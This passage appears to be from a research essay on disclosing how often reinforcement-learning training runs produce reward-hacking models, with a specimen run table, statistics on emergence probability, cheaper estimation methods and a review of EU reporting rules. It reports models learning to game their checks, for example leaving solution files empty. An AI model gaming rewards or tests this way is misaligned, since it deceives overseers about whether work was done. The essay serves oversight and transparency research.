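| 6 | Hardware fault at step 60 | – | Not tested | Not tested |
| 7 | Finished, collapsed | – | 0.0% | 0% |
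| 8 | Finished | – | 0.0% | 44% |
| 9 | Stopped at step 230 | 210 | 52.0% | 17% |
| 10 | Finished | – | 0.6% | 42% |
| 11 | Finished | 330 | 71.0% | 11% |
| 12 | Finished | – | 0.2% | 40% |

A typical launch post would state only that the model hacks in 1.0% of episodes. That figure is accurate (five hacks in 500 episodes, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 2.3% for this model), and it may be all that a user choosing a model needs. The full disclosure also shows that more than a third of the training runs produced models that learned the hack, and that the released model rarely hacks partly because the developer screened the runs.

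The reader can also check how much the exclusions matter. Counting only the nine finished runs would lower the estimate of p to 22%. Including the run lost to the hardware fault would make the estimate 42% (5 of 12) if that run would have learned the hack, and 33% (4 of 12) if not.

The conditional hacking rate, h, is high. The two finished runs that learned the hack used it in 86% and 71% of episodes. Runs 4 and 9 had lower rates, but the developer stopped them early, when hacking may still have been increasing. The average hacking rate of the nine finished runs is about 18%, and no run's rate was within 16 percentage points of that average.

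The estimate of 36% applies only to runs of 400 steps. The model in run 11 learned the hack at step 330, so longer runs might well produce more hacking models. Wong and colleagues extended runs from 400 to 800 steps to check their own results.

Finally, the reader can estimate how likely later models trained with the same procedure are to hack. If p is 36% and the developer's screening misses one hacking run in five, the earlier screening formula gives a 10% chance that a released model hacks. All 12 runs used the same pretrained model, so the reader can't tell from them what would happen after a new pretraining run.

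### The cost of certainty

If a procedure has emergence probability p, the chance that n independent runs all stay clean is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, a researcher needs enough clean runs to make this chance less than 5%. The last column shows how many runs are necessary if one of them learns the hack:

| To show that p is below | Runs needed if none learns the hack | Runs needed if one does |
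|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These are one-sided limits, which suit a researcher who only wants to know how high p could be. A two-sided interval puts half of the 5% at each end, so its upper limit is higher. After three clean runs, the one-sided limit is 63% and the two-sided limit is 71%.

Even experiments with many runs are affordable for small models. *Steering RL Training* reported a cost of $60 per run, so 59 runs would cost about $3,500 and 299 would cost about $18,000. Deng and colleagues did 325 training runs with 33 recipes, using about 9,000 hours on A100 chips, or about 28 hours per run.

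Some outcomes are too rare for even experiments of this size to produce reliably. The color-and-shape researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating competently. The 95% interval for the chance that a training run produces such an agent is therefore about 0.005% to 1.1%. If the true chance is 1 in 512, an experiment with 59 runs would have only an 11% chance of producing at least one.

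The makers of Pythia had considered it too expensive to repeat pretraining with different seeds, but *PolyPythias* (2025) did so for the smaller models. It added 45 runs to the existing five, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent across seeds, and the extra runs made it possible to identify outliers. That consistency is encouraging for ordinary language ability, but the experiment did not include reinforcement learning with a loophole.

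### When a full run cannot be repeated

A developer who can afford only one large run has three cheaper sources of evidence:

| Substitute | What it estimates | Chance it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Several short continuations from one checkpoint | How often training from that point leads to the hack within the added steps | Everything before the checkpoint, and hacks that emerge later |
| Many seeds of a smaller model | p for the smaller model, and which procedures are riskier | Differences due to size, including hacks the small model can't find |
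| Onset curves for each environment in the large run | When this model learned each hack | All variation between runs |

**Short continuations.** Each continuation should restore the checkpoint's optimizer state (the running averages that set the size of updates) and use a new seed. This method can misestimate p because the outcome may already be settled by the time the checkpoint is saved. Suppose that by step 200, half of all runs have begun to hack and are certain to learn it, while the other half have a 10% chance of learning it later. The overall p is 55%, but continuations from one checkpoint would give an estimate near 100% or near 10%, depending on which kind of run it came from.

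Continuations can also be too short. Jiang and colleagues continued ten pairs of runs from step 120 to step 360 and published the results for every seed. In seed 12 with the self-report penalty, the model left the solution file empty in 7% of attempts at step 120, 47% at step 240 and 100% at step 360. If that run had stopped at step 240, it would have shown a serious decline but not a complete collapse.

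A developer could also start several continuations from each of several checkpoints in the same run. If only some continuations from step 100 learn the hack but all those from step 200 do, the outcome was probably settled between those steps. This is an inference from how training works. Jiang and colleagues continued each run only once, so their results don't test it.

There is direct evidence that small models can help predict when larger ones begin to hack. Deng and colleagues used SimHack and ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters to predict the onset of hacking in a model with 4 billion, with an average error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of the larger model to predict the median onset of five others gave an average error of 23.5%. SimHack also ranked the recipes more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual order, compared with 0.67 for the five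 real runs.

These results are for onset, not p. Runs that never reached the cut-off were counted as reaching it at the last step. The small and large models also trained on the same pool of problems with the same kind of loophole. No one has tested whether ten small runs could predict p for a frontier model, which is far larger and trains in many environments.

The effect of chance may also depend on model size. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to write code, with three seeds for each of three training sets. The standard deviation of the final scores was about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points for the smaller model and at most about 0.5 for the larger one. The training sets ranked in the same order at both sizes. This suggests that small models are better for comparing procedures than for estimating how much runs of a larger model will vary.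 But three seeds give only a rough estimate of variation, and results in the Greek-language experiment differed widely between seeds at 35 billion parameters.

Small models can also make a training procedure look safer than it is. If a hack requires finding a flaw in complicated testing software, a small model may never find it in 100 runs, even if a large model finds it every time.

Large runs often train in many environments at once, and a report should include an onset curve for each one, which plots the hacking rate over the course of training. These curves show which loopholes the model found, in what order, and how quickly each hack spread, but not how often another run would find the same loopholes.

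Estimating that chance from how common a hack was when training began can be misleading. Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the study's 50% cut-off. Curves are more useful when a developer collects them for the same environment across several production runs, because they then also give a rough estimate of p.

The best affordable evidence would probably combine all three. A developer could use many small runs to identify the riskiest environments, onset curves to check whether the large model learns the same hacks, and a few continuations to test how much the outcome still depends on chance. No study has shown how to combine these results into a single estimate of p, so the developer should report them separately.

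### Existing standards and rules

Reporting standards for AI models have mostly dealt with tests of finished models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report gets 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 points for each it partially satisfies and 0 points for each it doesn't satisfy. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard to find where they could improve. The same scale would suit the eight items above. A developer who gave the number of runs but no reasons for excluding some would get half a point for the first item.

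The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is closer to a legal requirement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers can choose to follow the Code to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. Developers who sign the Code's safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before release. The report must describe the training method and data, give all test results relevant to serious risks, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

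The Code does not require developers to state how many training runs they made or how many of those runs led to a harmful behavior. It requires rigorous testing, and its examples include large enough samples, measures of statistical power, and repeating tests under different conditions, but these all concern tests of an existing model. The Code defines reproducibility as getting consistent test results from the same data, code and conditions, so a developer can meet that standard without repeating the training.

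Run-level figures would still fit under some of the Code's other requirements. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, explain why they consider the risk acceptable, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. They must also describe how versions planned for the next six months may differ in their capabilities and tendencies. If four of 11 training runs produced a model that hacks, that result would be relevant to each of these requirements, and a developer could report it under the current Code.

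### Cost, secrecy and relevance

None of the eight items requires extra frontier runs, so the cost objection hardly applies to them. A developer can report a single run, but should state whether it was the only run or the best of 20. If the developer claims that a training method prevents hacking, however, it is reasonable to expect repeats on a small model, because these cost only thousands of dollars.

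Secrecy is a more serious concern, because others could infer a company's computing power from the number of large runs it reports, and a detailed account of a loophole could help others exploit it. But a developer can report how many runs learned a hack without describing the hack or the size of the runs. Developers could also follow the Code's precedent, under which the AI Office gets the full report and the public version can be a summary that leaves out sensitive commercial information.

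Voluntary disclosure may penalize the more honest company. A company that reports four hacking runs out of 11 may look worse than a rival that had more failures but reports only a clean released model. A common standard would reduce this problem, especially if it required companies to report how many runs they stopped or rolled back, since those runs are the easiest to leave out.

Other training runs are mostly irrelevant to people who use only the released model, so a report should put that model's own hacking rate first. But the other runs help these users judge the developer's screening. In the specimen, the clean result depends on the developer having recognized four hacking runs, so a user has good reason to ask how the developer detected them and whether it could have missed a fifth.
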